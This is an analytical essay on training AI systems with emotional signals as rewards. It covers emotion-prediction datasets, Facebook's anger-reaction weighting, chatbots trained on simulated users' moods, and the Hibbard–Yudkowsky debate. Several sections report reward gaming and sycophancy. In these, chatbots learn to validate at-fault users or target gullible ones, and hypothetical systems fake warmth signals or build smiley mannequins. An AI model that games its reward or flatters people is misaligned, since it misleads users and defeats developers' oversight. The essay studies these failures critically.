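### An earlier model for text

The method of training on differences between scores came from earlier work on written scenarios. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples for testing whether language models can predict common moral judgements. Its section on utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about as much wellbeing as possible, contains about 23,000 pairs of scenarios. Crowd workers wrote the scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for a typical American. Other workers ranked them again, and the researchers discarded those that caused substantial disagreement. In one pair, somebody eats either an apple or a capsule of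 laundry detergent, and it turns out to be sour.

The best model ordered 81.9 per cent of pairs correctly on the ordinary test. On a harder version, designed to remove superficial clues, it managed 67.4 per cent. Language models have improved enormously since 2020, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest. The mistakes are still instructive, because they show what a good score on pairs can hide. The researchers examined the scores, or utilities, that one of their models gave to some scenarios outside the test:

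| Scenario | Utility |
|---|---|
| Winning $100,000 | 15.2 |
| Winning $101,000 | 14.9 |
| Winning $101,101 | 11.5 |
| A cup that is half full | 0.2 |
| A cup that is half empty | −1.7 |

The model also rated the death of everyone on Earth above a severe car accident. The examples that Hendrycks and colleagues print mostly compare similar situations, such as learning that you have cancer on your birthday or on your wedding day. A test on such pairs might never reveal this kind of error, because a model could order every pair correctly and still put whole categories of events in the wrong order. A system that used the utilities as an objective would constantly compare very different outcomes.

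### Can emotions predict pleasantness?

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to predict the V2V rankings from the workers' emotion labels, without using the videos. When their formula used only how much joy workers reported for each clip, it ordered 51 per cent of pairs correctly, about the same as chance. With all 27 emotions, it ordered 89.6 per cent correctly, slightly better than the best video model. They conclude that the presence of positive emotions alone isn't enough to predict how pleasant people will find a clip.

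The joy result weakly supports that conclusion, because joy is only one of many pleasant emotions on the list. A clip of a sleeping puppy might produce adoration and calmness but no joy, and a formula that counts only joy would give two such clips the same score. A fairer test would have added up all the pleasant emotions.

The 89.6 per cent figure is better evidence that a full range of emotions carries information about pleasantness. But it is probably inflated, because the researchers chose many of the pairs for having very different emotion labels from workers but similar emotion predictions from models. This made the pairs easier for a formula that used the workers' labels and harder for a model that had only the video. A platform would also have only the video, since it has no labels for a new one until people have watched it and answered questions.

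### What the workers were asked

Workers reported their own feelings in VCE, but for V2V, Mazeika and colleagues asked them which clip *other* workers would find more pleasant, and told them to use their own view if they were uncertain. A woman who loves horror films might therefore rank a horror clip below one of a kitten because she knows most people would. Workers could also imagine standing next to the person filming, which for a clip of a volcano would feel quite different from watching it on a phone. A V2V score is therefore closer to a common opinion about what is pleasant than to a record of how anyone felt.

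The dataset also leaves out most disagreement. Nine workers judged each pair, and the researchers kept it only if at least eight agreed. If we assume the judgements are independent, we can work out which pairs they would keep.

| People who would choose the more popular clip | Chance of keeping the pair |
|---|---|
| 95% | 93% |
| 70% | 20% |
| 50% | 4% |

The model's 86.7 per cent is therefore its accuracy on questions with a fairly obvious answer. The way the labels were made guarantees that workers agreed with them at least 89 per cent of the time. Such questions are useful for checking whether a model gets the basics right. However, a recommender often has to choose between two videos that would divide people, and it has to predict which side a particular viewer would take.

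About 400 workers, most of them in the United States, labeled the two datasets. The researchers took the clips from sources they thought likely to provoke emotion, including forums devoted to cute animals, painful accidents and people behaving badly in public. They warn that reactions to political videos in particular can differ between populations. The labels also don't record a viewer's culture or personality, so the researchers discourage deploying models trained on the data.

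Another limitation is that workers answered right after watching a few seconds of video, so the labels don't record how a student feels after watching 200 clips at one in the morning, or the next day.

### Variety as an objective

A feed that maximised pleasantness might show people nothing but puppies. As a safeguard, Mazeika and colleagues suggest that AI systems should also pursue emodiversity, the variety of emotions that people experience. They calculate a clip's emodiversity from y, the share of the total response that each emotion receives:

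emodiversity = exp(−Σ y ln y)

The part in brackets is the entropy, which is higher when the response is spread more evenly over more emotions. If a clip's response is half amusement, a quarter surprise and a quarter awe, the entropy is 1.04 and the emodiversity is 2.8, as if the clip had produced 2.8 equally strong emotions. Scores range from 1, for a clip that produces only one emotion, to 27, for a clip that produces all 27 equally. A clip that scored 27 would cause as much horror and disgust as joy, so the researchers say that negative emotions can be left out when the aim is to improve wellbeing.

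Mazeika and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Jordi Quoidbach and others as evidence that variety is healthy. The study linked emodiversity with less anxiety and depression. That is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, because depression may reduce the range of emotions a person feels. Mazeika and colleagues did not test whether watching more varied videos improves anyone's wellbeing.

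Their measure also differs from the one in that study. Quoidbach and his colleagues measured the variety of emotions that one person feels, whereas a clip's emodiversity combines the reactions of about 13 people. If half the viewers feel only amusement and half feel only disgust, the clip scores 2, although nobody felt more than one emotion. A feed that maximised this score could be full of clips that divide viewers, without giving any viewer a wider variety of emotions.

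The survey's instructions also pushed the scores up. Because most internet videos are at least a little amusing, workers who picked amusement had to pick another emotion too, so a clip that everybody found only funny could not score 1. A better test of the proposal would follow the same people for several weeks, randomly assign some of them a more varied feed, and compare how the two groups fare.

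### Video models since 2022

Later models have done somewhat better on VCE. *StimuVAR* (Guo, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) builds on the observation that a brief event often causes most of the emotion. In a 20-second dashcam video, for example, a rock may fall onto the road within two seconds, and a model that looks at a few evenly spaced frames could miss it. StimuVAR measures how much the picture changes between frames and takes more of its frames from moments of sudden change. This raised top-3 accuracy from 68.4 to 70.9 per cent, and further changes, including training on written explanations of viewers' reactions, raised it to 73.5 per cent. When the model's guess had to match the single strongest emotion, accuracy was 48.3 per cent.

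Guo and colleagues also tested nine models that could describe videos but had not been trained on VCE. The models' top-3 accuracy ranged from 10.5 to 38.6 per cent, and only one did better than always guessing amusement. Being able to describe a video was evidently not enough to predict how it would make people feel.

StimuVAR's ability carried over only partly to other videos. On a set of longer YouTube and Flickr videos, its accuracy was 40.5 per cent, even though it had to choose between eight emotions instead of 27, which should be easier. It still did better than any of the general models, but a platform couldn't assume that a score on one collection would hold for the videos its users watch.

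A single label per clip also hides changes in feeling. A viewer may be curious as a man climbs a tree, surprised when he swings from a rope and pained when he hits the ground. *Benchmarking Dynamic Affective Reasoning* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides 15,087 of the VCE clips into segments of about six seconds. A model gets a segment right if it roughly locates the segment and correctly names the viewer's emotion. The best model without special training was right 17.9 per cent of the time, and one the researchers trained for the task was right 28.6 per cent of the time.

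These scores are lower than StimuVAR's 73.5 per cent, but the task is harder and the labels are of a different kind. A language model chose the emotions for each segment, using the three leading candidates from the workers' answers about the whole clip, and two other models checked its choices. No viewer reported a feeling for each segment, so the scores measure how often one model's answer matches another model's guess about what the viewer felt.

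Neither study tested the leading commercial models, so the results may well understate what the best systems of 2026 can do. Other recent work points to similar weaknesses. In *GRACE*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to predict how viewers will react to adverts, and argue that standard models process each frame as a whole and miss the small actions that cause the reaction. *Oddly satisfying* videos, such as those of paint mixing or soap being cut, are a good test of what else a model may miss, since little happens in them. According to *PI-MLLM* (2026), people's reactions to these videos depend on how the sensory experience unfolds and what each channel contributes to it. A model trained on silent clips could misjudge the same clips with the sound on.

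### Average people and particular people

Language models look far better when researchers compare them with average ratings. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) gave several models words and images that large groups of people had already rated. On one set of images, GPT-4o's ratings of pleasantness correlated at 0.89 with people's average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.81 for arousal, which is how stirring or calming an image is. Some of this success may be memory, because the word ratings date from 1999 and the image ratings from 2017, so both could have been in GPT-4o's training data.

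A high correlation with the average doesn't make a model good at predicting individuals. Suppose half of a group rates a boxing match 7 out of 7 for pleasantness and the other half rates it 3. A model that answers 5 has the average exactly right and is wrong by two points about everybody. The loss of accuracy is easy to calculate if the model knows nothing about the person:

correlation with one person's ratings = correlation with the average × √(share of variation due to the images)

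If differences between images explain 40 per cent of the variation in people's ratings, and differences between people explain the rest, a model whose predictions have a correlation of 0.89 with the average ratings would have a correlation of 0.56 with an individual's ratings.

Ogg and colleagues ran each model 20 times, as if it were 20 participants, and its ratings of the same item always varied less than people's did. A platform that used repeated runs as a simulated audience would therefore underestimate how much its users disagree.

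Shu, Joshi and colleagues (*Fluent but Unfeeling*, 2025) tested how well models predict what individuals feel. They collected about 33,700 Reddit posts in which people named their own feelings, covering 251 different emotions. They then hid the emotion words and asked models to fill them in. GPT-4o found the exact word 31 per cent of the time, or 36 per cent after seeing four similar posts with the answers included.

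An exact match is a strict standard, since "furious" and "angry" are close enough for many purposes. The researchers also broke each word down into eight basic emotions, plus whether it was positive or negative. At best, GPT-4o's answer matched the writer's on all of these 44 per cent of the time. The best models tended to choose a milder word than the writer had, such as "afraid" for "terrified", and to use "anxious" or "frustrated" for feelings that people described in many different ways. A system that relied on such predictions might not distinguish a video that unsettles someone from one that terrifies them. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same family, so newer systems have probably improved on these scores.

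Shu and colleagues then took 213 posts in which GPT-4o's answer and the writer's word clearly differed, and showed both words to three emotion experts without revealing which was which. The experts preferred the model's word in 97 cases and the writer's in 89, by majority vote. They thought both words fitted in five cases, and all three disagreed in the other 22.

The model's errors may matter even if its answers are as plausible as the truth. The writers were describing their own feelings, and an expert reading a few hundred words has no better access to those feelings than the model does. If a man writes that he felt relieved at his father's funeral, every expert might think "heartbroken" is the better word and still be wrong about him. A developer who checked predicted emotions by asking outside judges whether the predictions seemed reasonable could approve a model that is systematically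 wrong about unusual people.

### Personality and culture

A model needs information about individuals to predict their reactions well, as appraisal theory would suggest. *Persona-E²* (2026) provides data that links readers' personality traits with their emotional reactions to written events. It reports that personality affects these reactions, and that suitable prompts help models, especially large ones, reason about a particular reader. However, its labels are hard to reproduce because annotators differ so much.

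Differences between cultures raise a similar problem. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) finds that emotion-related features inside language models align with the ratings that English and Chinese speakers give to words. Words are an easy case, though, because people in two countries might agree that "failure" is an unpleasant word and still feel different emotions when they fail.

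*CULEMO* (2025) is a more demanding test, in which models predict the emotions of people in the United Arab Emirates, the United States, Ethiopia, Germany, India and Mexico. Each model answers with and without a sentence telling it which country it lives in. Comparing the answers can help show why a model fails. If the added sentence improves its predictions, the model had the relevant knowledge but wasn't using it. Otherwise, it may never have learned how people there react, and a developer would need to collect more data from that country.

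Even within one country, a platform would need to learn about each viewer from her own reactions. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that heart-rate monitors and recordings of brain activity could eventually make models better than people at predicting emotions. Such devices record a reaction that has already begun, so they would mainly supply training data. They would avoid some of the errors in self-reports. But a viewer's heart may race because she is enjoying a thriller or because the video has upset her, and the platform might still have to ask her which.

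## What has happened when emotional signals were used as the objective?

In 2016 Facebook gave its users five alternatives to the like button: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". A year later its ranking formula began counting each of these reactions as five likes. Merrill and Oremus (2021) used leaked company documents to trace what followed in their *Washington Post* article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*.

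Facebook wanted to reverse a decline in how much people posted and talked to one another. Its engineers reasoned that an emoji takes more effort than a like, so it probably means the post made a stronger impression. The formula therefore rewarded strong feelings of any kind. Mark Zuckerberg encouraged users to press "angry" to show they disliked something, although this would make Facebook show them more of it.

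The table applies the weights, measured in likes, to two invented posts. A wedding photo gets 400 likes and 50 "love" reactions, and a false rumour about a school gets 100 likes and 120 "angry" reactions.

| Period | Weight of "angry" | Weight of "love" | Wedding photo | Rumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 650 | 700 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 | 600 | 580 |
| Earlier in 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 475 | 280 |
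| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 | 500 | 100 |

Real scores also depended on many other signals, but the example shows how a post could reach the top of the feed by making people angry.

Early on, a Facebook employee warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Employees proposed cutting the weight of angry reactions several times that year, but Facebook dropped a worldwide change at the last minute because it would have meant treating some emotions differently from others. On the other side of the argument, one employee called anger a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that protest movements against corrupt governments might depend on posts that provoke it.

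Facebook finally stopped counting "angry" reactions in 2020, after further research found that users disliked getting them on their own posts. Its data scientists found that people then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. Facebook made other changes at about the same time, such as no longer counting single-character comments, so ignoring angry reactions may not explain all of the improvement.

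Critics thought the *Post* had overstated the role of anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that Facebook had raised the weight of all the new emojis, and Reason (2021) pointed out that people used "love" far more often. The weekly totals were 11 billion clicks on "love" and 429 million on "angry". Overall, the formula rewarded affection far more than anger. But a feed ranks posts against one another, so a post like the rumour would still get its position from angry reactions, however many people loved other posts.

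Facebook counted emojis as a kind of engagement, so this episode is weak evidence against the remedy that Mazeika and colleagues propose, which depends on whether a feeling is pleasant. The final change even gives the remedy some support, since distinguishing anger from love apparently removed harmful content without reducing activity. The emojis were also a poor record of mood. Facebook's internal name for "sad" was "sorry", which suggests that people often pressed it to console a friend.

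### Faces, pulses and typed replies

Researchers had meanwhile tried other emotional signals on a much smaller scale. In *Learning via social awareness* (2018), Natasha Jaques and colleagues showed people drawings from Sketch RNN, a model that sketches everyday objects stroke by stroke, and recorded their faces with a webcam. A second model estimated how much amusement, contentment, surprise, sadness or concentration each face showed. Because resting faces differ widely from person to person, the researchers compared each estimate with that person's average expression. They used the results as feedback to improve the sketches.

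Jaques and colleagues also worked on conversation, using the sentiment of people's replies as a reward. Typed replies are easier to collect than video, but people can type "haha" without smiling.

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Cui, Zhang and colleagues filmed people watching an AI agent do a task badly. They trained a network to infer from the viewers' faces which events were better or worse for the task. The agent then improved by learning from live reactions. The researchers could use the same network to evaluate a robot's movements as it handled objects.

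In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) trained a reward function on measurements of people's pulse, which changes when they are nervous, for instance when they drive fast around a bend. They gave the reward function to an agent learning to drive in a simulator. The agent learned faster and had fewer collisions while learning.

The last two studies used people's emotions only as evidence of what matters. A driver's nervousness suggests that a bend is dangerous, and the researchers could check what the agent had learned by counting collisions. A chatbot that comforts people is harder to check because it has no outcome as easy to count as collisions.

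### Training a chatbot on a simulated person's mood

Recent work has concentrated on chatbots like these. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, trained one to improve the mood of people played by another language model. The simulated people came from Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, written by a team at the same company, Tencent. Training works as follows:

1. The simulator, DeepSeek-V3, receives a profile to play. It includes a personality, a recent event, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting only to vent.
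2. The chatbot replies to the simulated person's opening message.
3. The simulator works out how someone with that profile would feel about the reply and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100. It then writes a response that fits the new mood.
4. The conversation continues for up to ten turns. It ends early if the person gets the emotional support they wanted or the score falls to zero.
5. The final score, divided by 100, becomes the reward, and training makes the replies in high-scoring conversations more likely.

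This reward reflects more of the conversation than a thumbs-up does, because a soothing first reply earns little if the person feels worse by the eighth turn. It still doesn't account for how the person feels after the conversation ends.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 500 scenarios they had written. Their best version had to write out its thoughts before each reply.

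| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average final emotion score | 13.3 | 79.2 |
| Conversations ending at the top of the scale | 2% | 42% |
| Conversations ending below 10 | 76% | 9% |
| Average emotion score in everyday chat | 37.8 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics score | 77.8 | 76.6 |

The trained model came close to Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 82.4 on the emotional test. With training, praise and what the researchers call "deep empathy" became much more common in the model's replies, while advice stayed rare. Some of this might be sycophancy, because "deep empathy" here includes agreeing with the user's view, and praise includes praising what the user did.

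### When the judge of feeling is a model

The V in RLVER stands for "verifiable", a term from training on mathematics, where a program can check whether an answer is right. Wang and colleagues call their scores verifiable because the simulator follows set steps to derive them from the profile and the conversation. But no real person takes part in the conversation, so there are no human feelings to check the scores against. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls empathetic conversation "inherently non-verifiable" because it has no single right answer.

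DeepSeek-V3 also played the users in the test. The rise from 13.3 to 79.2 is therefore good evidence that the chatbot learned to satisfy this simulator, but weaker evidence that it would comfort a person. OpenAI had a similar problem when it trained GPT-4o on thumbs-up ratings and then relied partly on those ratings to test it.

To validate the emotion scores, Zhang, Ma and colleagues compared them with results from a questionnaire that psychologists use to assess relationships between counsellors and clients, and found a correlation of 0.82. But DeepSeek-V3 had filled in the questionnaire, using the private thoughts it had written for the simulated people. In a more useful check, four human annotators read 100 moments from conversations and decided whether the person's mood should rise or fall. The simulator agreed with each annotator 85.3 per cent of the time on average, more often than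 the annotators agreed with one another (78.5 per cent).

This suggests that the simulator's scores match conventional ideas about what cheers people up. It doesn't show that the scores rise or fall by the right amount, which matters when training maximises them. The annotators were also guessing how someone else would feel. Replacing DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o or Gemini produced similar rankings of chatbots, so the results don't depend on one simulator. All of the simulators could still make the same mistakes.

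One likely mistake in simulating users is making them too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people who were using AI agents for practical tasks. The simulated users were excessively cooperative, rarely showed realistic frustration and gave more positive feedback than the real people. *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026) describes the same weakness in simulations of emotional support, where the simulated person often explains the problem clearly and accepts help within a few turns.

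Making the simulated people harder to please can make training less effective. Wang and colleagues compared a simulator that accepted 52 per cent of the chatbot's strategies with a more demanding one that accepted 33 per cent. When tested on the demanding simulator, the chatbot trained on it scored 44.7, while the chatbot trained on the easier one scored 59.6. They suggest that a model learns little when almost nothing it tries works. Developers therefore have a practical reason to train on simulated people who are easier to comfort than many real users.

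### Refining the reward

Later systems mostly try to improve what the judge scores or when it does so. In *Kardia-R1* (2025), a model grades each turn against written criteria, such as whether the reply suits the user's emotions and personality. *Echo-N1* (2025) trains a companion chatbot with two reward models, one for empathy and one for how human the chatbot seems.

*PERM* (2026) takes the harmonic mean of three scores, one of which estimates whether the person would feel understood. Here, that is three divided by the sum of 1/score. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25, so the chatbot can't make up for failing on one criterion by excelling on the others.

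A single score for a whole conversation can't show which replies helped. *EIBench* (2026) adds a reward for each turn that leaves the simulated user less upset or more willing to engage. *Evolving Support Priorities* instead changes what counts as a good reply as the conversation progresses, because someone may need reassurance first and practical guidance later.

Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue*, kept the emotion reward and changed which people the chatbot practises on. They defined 24 types of simulated user by how readily they open up, how upset they are and how much they trust the chatbot. Training then gives more practice with types the chatbot satisfies about half the time:

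priority = 1 − 2 × |success rate − 0.5|

A type the chatbot satisfies half the time gets a priority of 1, and one it satisfies 90 per cent of the time gets 0.2. The full method also gives the chatbot extra practice with types it has rarely met, and never drops a type entirely.

| Model | Simulated emotion score | Human rating (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 53.9 | 2.3 |
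| RLVER-style training | 72.0 | 3.0 |
| Wei and colleagues' method | 79.2 | 3.5 |

Three human annotators who didn't know which system produced each conversation gave the highest ratings to the model with the highest emotion score. This is the best evidence in this line of work that the gains aren't confined to the simulator's own scores. But the annotators were reading conversations with simulated people, so their ratings show only that the replies looked supportive to an observer.

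Wei and colleagues also describe a conversation in which flattery failed. A simulated illustrator complains that her partner dismisses her art. The RLVER-style chatbot joins in her contempt for him, and her score falls from 40 to 10. The new chatbot recognises that she wants someone to take her work seriously, and her score rises to 98. The researchers chose this example to showcase their method, but it shows that the simulator doesn't always reward agreement.

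### Users who want to hear that they were right

The simulator rewards agreement more or less depending partly on the people it plays. In RLVER's training scenarios, 24.6 per cent of the simulated users want to hear that they did nothing wrong, but the chatbot can't see this preference. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, varied the proportion of these users between zero and 50 per cent to see what the chatbot would learn.

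They tested each trained model on 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Before training, the model told 34 per cent of the at-fault posters and 61 per cent of the others that they were not in the wrong. Training without validation-seeking users barely changed the figure for at-fault posters. Each 10-point increase in the proportion of validation-seeking users raised that figure by 3 to 4 points.

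A chatbot could become more agreeable because it no longer recognises bad behaviour, or because it has become readier to excuse it. The researchers separated these explanations with two measures from signal detection theory:

discrimination = z(share of blameless posters endorsed) − z(share of at-fault posters endorsed)

criterion = −½ × [z(share of blameless posters endorsed) + z(share of at-fault posters endorsed)]

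Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A lower criterion means the model endorses everyone more readily. When the proportion of validation-seeking users rose from zero to half, the criterion fell by 0.46 and discrimination rose slightly, by 0.12. These changes imply that the model would endorse about 50 per cent of the posters at fault and 79 per cent of the others.

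Asking for honesty reduced the effect only slightly. Some test messages asked the model to say directly if the poster was in the wrong. Across the models trained with a quarter or half validation-seeking users, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points with this request and by 13 without it. So training on users who wanted validation also affected the replies to people who wanted criticism. Standard sycophancy tests barely detected the change.

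When the chatbot could see each user's goal during training, it endorsed at least 96 per cent of the people who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with most others. Hiding the goals prevented this targeting but made the chatbot lenient with everyone. Williams and colleagues found similar targeting when users' messages revealed who was gullible.

Emotional rewards don't seem to be the only cause of this leniency. The researchers replaced the emotion score with a rating of the whole conversation, given by the same model that played the users but without access to their profiles or hidden goals. When half the users in training sought validation, endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty was still 13 points higher than when none did, compared with 17 points higher under the emotion reward. The rating probably reflected users' wish for approval,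 because the model could still see how they had reacted. When no users in training wanted validation, neither reward made the chatbot noticeably more lenient.

A developer could leave users who want approval out of a simulation, but would then be training for a population that doesn't exist. A company that trained on real customers' moods would have to decide whose feelings should count for less, and the customers who want approval may be among its most loyal.

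The effect also appeared in chatbots that other teams had released. Five of the six that Zhang, Xie and colleagues could use were more likely than their starting models to endorse posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. The share of these posters endorsed rose from 30 to 64 per cent for Kardia-R1, but by only 3 to 6 points for one version of RLVER. These chatbots differ from their starting models in several ways, so the comparison can't identify the cause. The controlled experiments can, but they used simulated users, mostly one small model and single replies.

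### Hume AI and life after the session

Hume AI, a New York company founded in 2021, stated its aim as emotional wellbeing and built models that work with emotional expression in the voice. In January 2026, Google DeepMind licensed its technology and hired its chief executive, the psychologist Alan Cowen, along with several engineers, according to eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026). PYMNTS's *Google Recruits Hume CEO Alan Cowen to Bolster Voice AI Efforts* describes the deal as a way to improve Google's voice products.

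Hume continued without him. Simplify's *Hume AI*, a company profile on a jobs site, repeats Hume's claim that its revenue is heading above $100 million, from work with leading AI laboratories and other businesses. If so, Hume's influence on wellbeing now depends heavily on what those customers choose to optimise. The licence and the revenue suggest that businesses find its technology useful, but they aren't evidence that it has made anyone happier.

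No published result shows that any of these systems improved a person's life after the session ended. Facebook's data scientists measured what people saw and how active they were, and the early experiments measured reactions to sketches or performance on a task. The chatbot studies couldn't have measured later effects, because their users were simulated and didn't exist outside the conversation.

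## How would an emotional objective fail under strong optimisation?

So far, researchers have rewarded only fairly weak systems based on people's feelings, but the argument about what a much stronger system would do is older than those experiments. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, started it with *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a short article on how to make such machines safe. He rejected fixed laws like Isaac Asimov's because a clever enough machine would look for loopholes. He wanted machines to have an emotion instead, an "unconditional love for all humans".

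Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build the finished recogniser into a more capable machine as its source of reward. That machine would also learn to predict future happiness and use its predictions as values, along with predictions of health and wealth.

Hibbard had already noticed that a machine maximising average happiness might score higher if unhappy people died. Suppose nine people rate their happiness at 8 out of 10 and a tenth rates it at 2. The average is 7.4, and it rises to 8 if the tenth person dies. Hibbard later suggested giving the dead the lowest possible score. If that score is 0, the death would instead lower the average to 7.2.

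### Smiling people and smiley faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, objected in 2003 that a drug would satisfy this objective, and so would quintillions of tiny mannequins with happy faces. In a later book chapter, he asked whether the galaxy would end up covered in molecular pictures of smiley faces. An essay in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) adds that such a machine would start by making living people smile, so the method would seem to work in early tests.

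Hibbard gave two main answers. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, a mailing-list post, argued that an intelligent machine would predict the long-term effects of its actions and learn that happiness goes with friends, freedom and enough to eat, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the smiley scenario contradictory because it requires a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

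Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart is different from deciding whether they belong in the same category. Any image program can tell a photograph of a smiling woman from a drawing of a smiley. Whether it counts both as happy depends on how it generalised from its training examples, which may have included no smileys. Hibbard answered in *Re: Two draft papers* (2006) that people broadly agree on what a human is, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn the same categories.

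By then Hibbard had also given up the fixed recogniser. In his 2004 design, one part of the machine keeps learning who is human and who is happy, and is rewarded when people agree with it. Another part learns how to make those people happy. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would arise with the agreement signal, because the machine could build tiny speakers that voiced agreement.

Hibbard was right that an intelligent machine is unlikely to mistake a smiley for a happy person. A present-day language model can easily explain the difference. But the 2001 design could fail without such a mistake. Its reward comes from the recogniser, so a machine that understood mannequins perfectly would still gain by building them if they triggered the recogniser. Hibbard's example of his wife assumes the point in dispute. He cares about her as well as the sound of her voice, and the question is whether rewarding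 a machine for happy voices would make it care about the speakers.

Yudkowsky showed that good behaviour in early tests is compatible with disaster later, but not that disaster is likely. His scenario requires a recogniser that scores mannequins at least as highly as people, training that produces a machine optimising for that score, and nobody able to stop it.

Hibbard later took the problem more seriously. In his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he includes a utility function meant to keep an agent from corrupting the source of its reward, and warns that simple designs won't work. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Heylighen repeats Hibbard's objection to the smileys and doubts that language models have goals of their own, but accepts that AI agents do exploit loopholes in their rewards.

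### The signal without the feeling

A more ordinary system could fail in the same way. A companion app might measure the warmth in its users' voices and train its chatbot to increase that warmth. The easiest way to do this may be to get users to say "I love you" before they hang up. Their voices would become warmer, though a lonely user might feel worse. If the developers forbid the chatbot from asking for this, it could instead learn to bring up grandchildren whenever the app samples the user's voice, or to end calls just before the user's mood drops.

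The voice model could be very accurate on ordinary speech and still fail when a chatbot is optimised to raise its score, because ordinary speech contains few attempts to fool it. Adding a camera and a questionnaire the next morning would make cheating harder, since the chatbot would have to raise all three scores together. Cheating would still be possible, though, and a more capable chatbot would have more ways to do it.

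People can also produce the signal without feeling the emotion. If a shop pays its assistants according to how often a camera records them smiling, they will smile whether or not they are happy.

### The feeling without the good it normally tracks

A perfect measure of feeling would prevent the trick with the voices, but not every failure. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about a pain in his chest, and it tells him he probably has indigestion. He feels real relief, and the system records it correctly, but he is still in danger.

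Measuring for longer helps if the pain comes back and frightens him. But if he dies, the readings stop, and their average would reflect only relief. Hibbard's rule about the dead would cover this case, but not the case of a man who slowly loses touch with his friends and doesn't mind. Designers would have to think of each such loss in advance.

Yudkowsky's drug is the extreme case. It would produce pleasant feelings while everything else people care about decayed, much as Nozick's experience machine would.

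### Pleasant moments in place of truth, autonomy and effort

Maximising a feeling can do harm even when the feeling is real and nothing false has caused it, because it can displace something else that matters. For example, a woman spends half an hour each evening on a language app. She can do drills, which teach her 12 new words a session and leave her mood at 5 out of 10, or play a game with words she already knows, which leaves her mood at 8 but teaches her nothing. A system that maximises her mood chooses the game every night, so after 30 evenings she has missed the 360 words that the drills would have taught her.

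Users can lose autonomy in the same way. Choosing is tiring, so an assistant that picks a user's meals, her holidays and the wording of her messages may make her calmer while she decides less and less for herself. A feed ranked by pleasantness would also hide unpleasant truths, such as an upsetting report about a flood, even if she lived beside the river.

An objective that counts only pleasantness is a subset proxy, meaning it counts only some of the things people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem therefore applies to it as it does to ad revenue. The system would keep unpleasant Spanish drills only if it predicted the pleasure of speaking Spanish years ahead and gave that pleasure enough weight.

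### When pleasantness could still beat watch time

Watch time also leaves out pleasantness, so an emotional objective can be badly incomplete and still be an improvement on watch time. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the impulsive and reflective selves gives a way to compare the two objectives. This example uses the earlier case, in which more moreish videos are also slightly better, and assumes that a video's value to the viewer is how pleasant it is. Videos she watches only because she can't stop feel neutral but still use up her evening. The platform chooses how moreish its videos are, on a scale from 0 to 1.

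| What the platform maximises | Moreishness it chooses | Videos watched | Net value to the viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch time | 0.90 | 19 | 0 |
| Total pleasantness | 0.90 | 19 | 0 |
| Average pleasantness per video | 0.38 | 10.6 | 5.9 |
| Net value to the viewer | 0.50 | 11 | 6.0 |

Total pleasantness does no better than watch time here. It rises with every small improvement in the videos and does not fall when compulsive viewing takes time from the rest of her life. The total would do better if being unable to stop felt bad. Average pleasantness does nearly as well as the ideal because neutral videos lower it, but a platform could raise the average by showing one wonderful clip and then nothing else.

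An emotional objective is therefore better than watch time if it can separate enjoyment from compulsion and if it compares the session with the viewer's alternatives. The second condition is hard to meet with scores like V2V's because they have no neutral point. The advantage is most reliable under light optimisation.

### Do warmer chatbots make more mistakes?

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether making chatbots warmer makes them less truthful. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to make the replies warmer without changing the facts. The new replies contained more empathy and validation. The researchers then trained five models on these replies, ranging from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o itself, and tested them on questions with checkable answers.

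| Test | Rise in error rate after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Resisting conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

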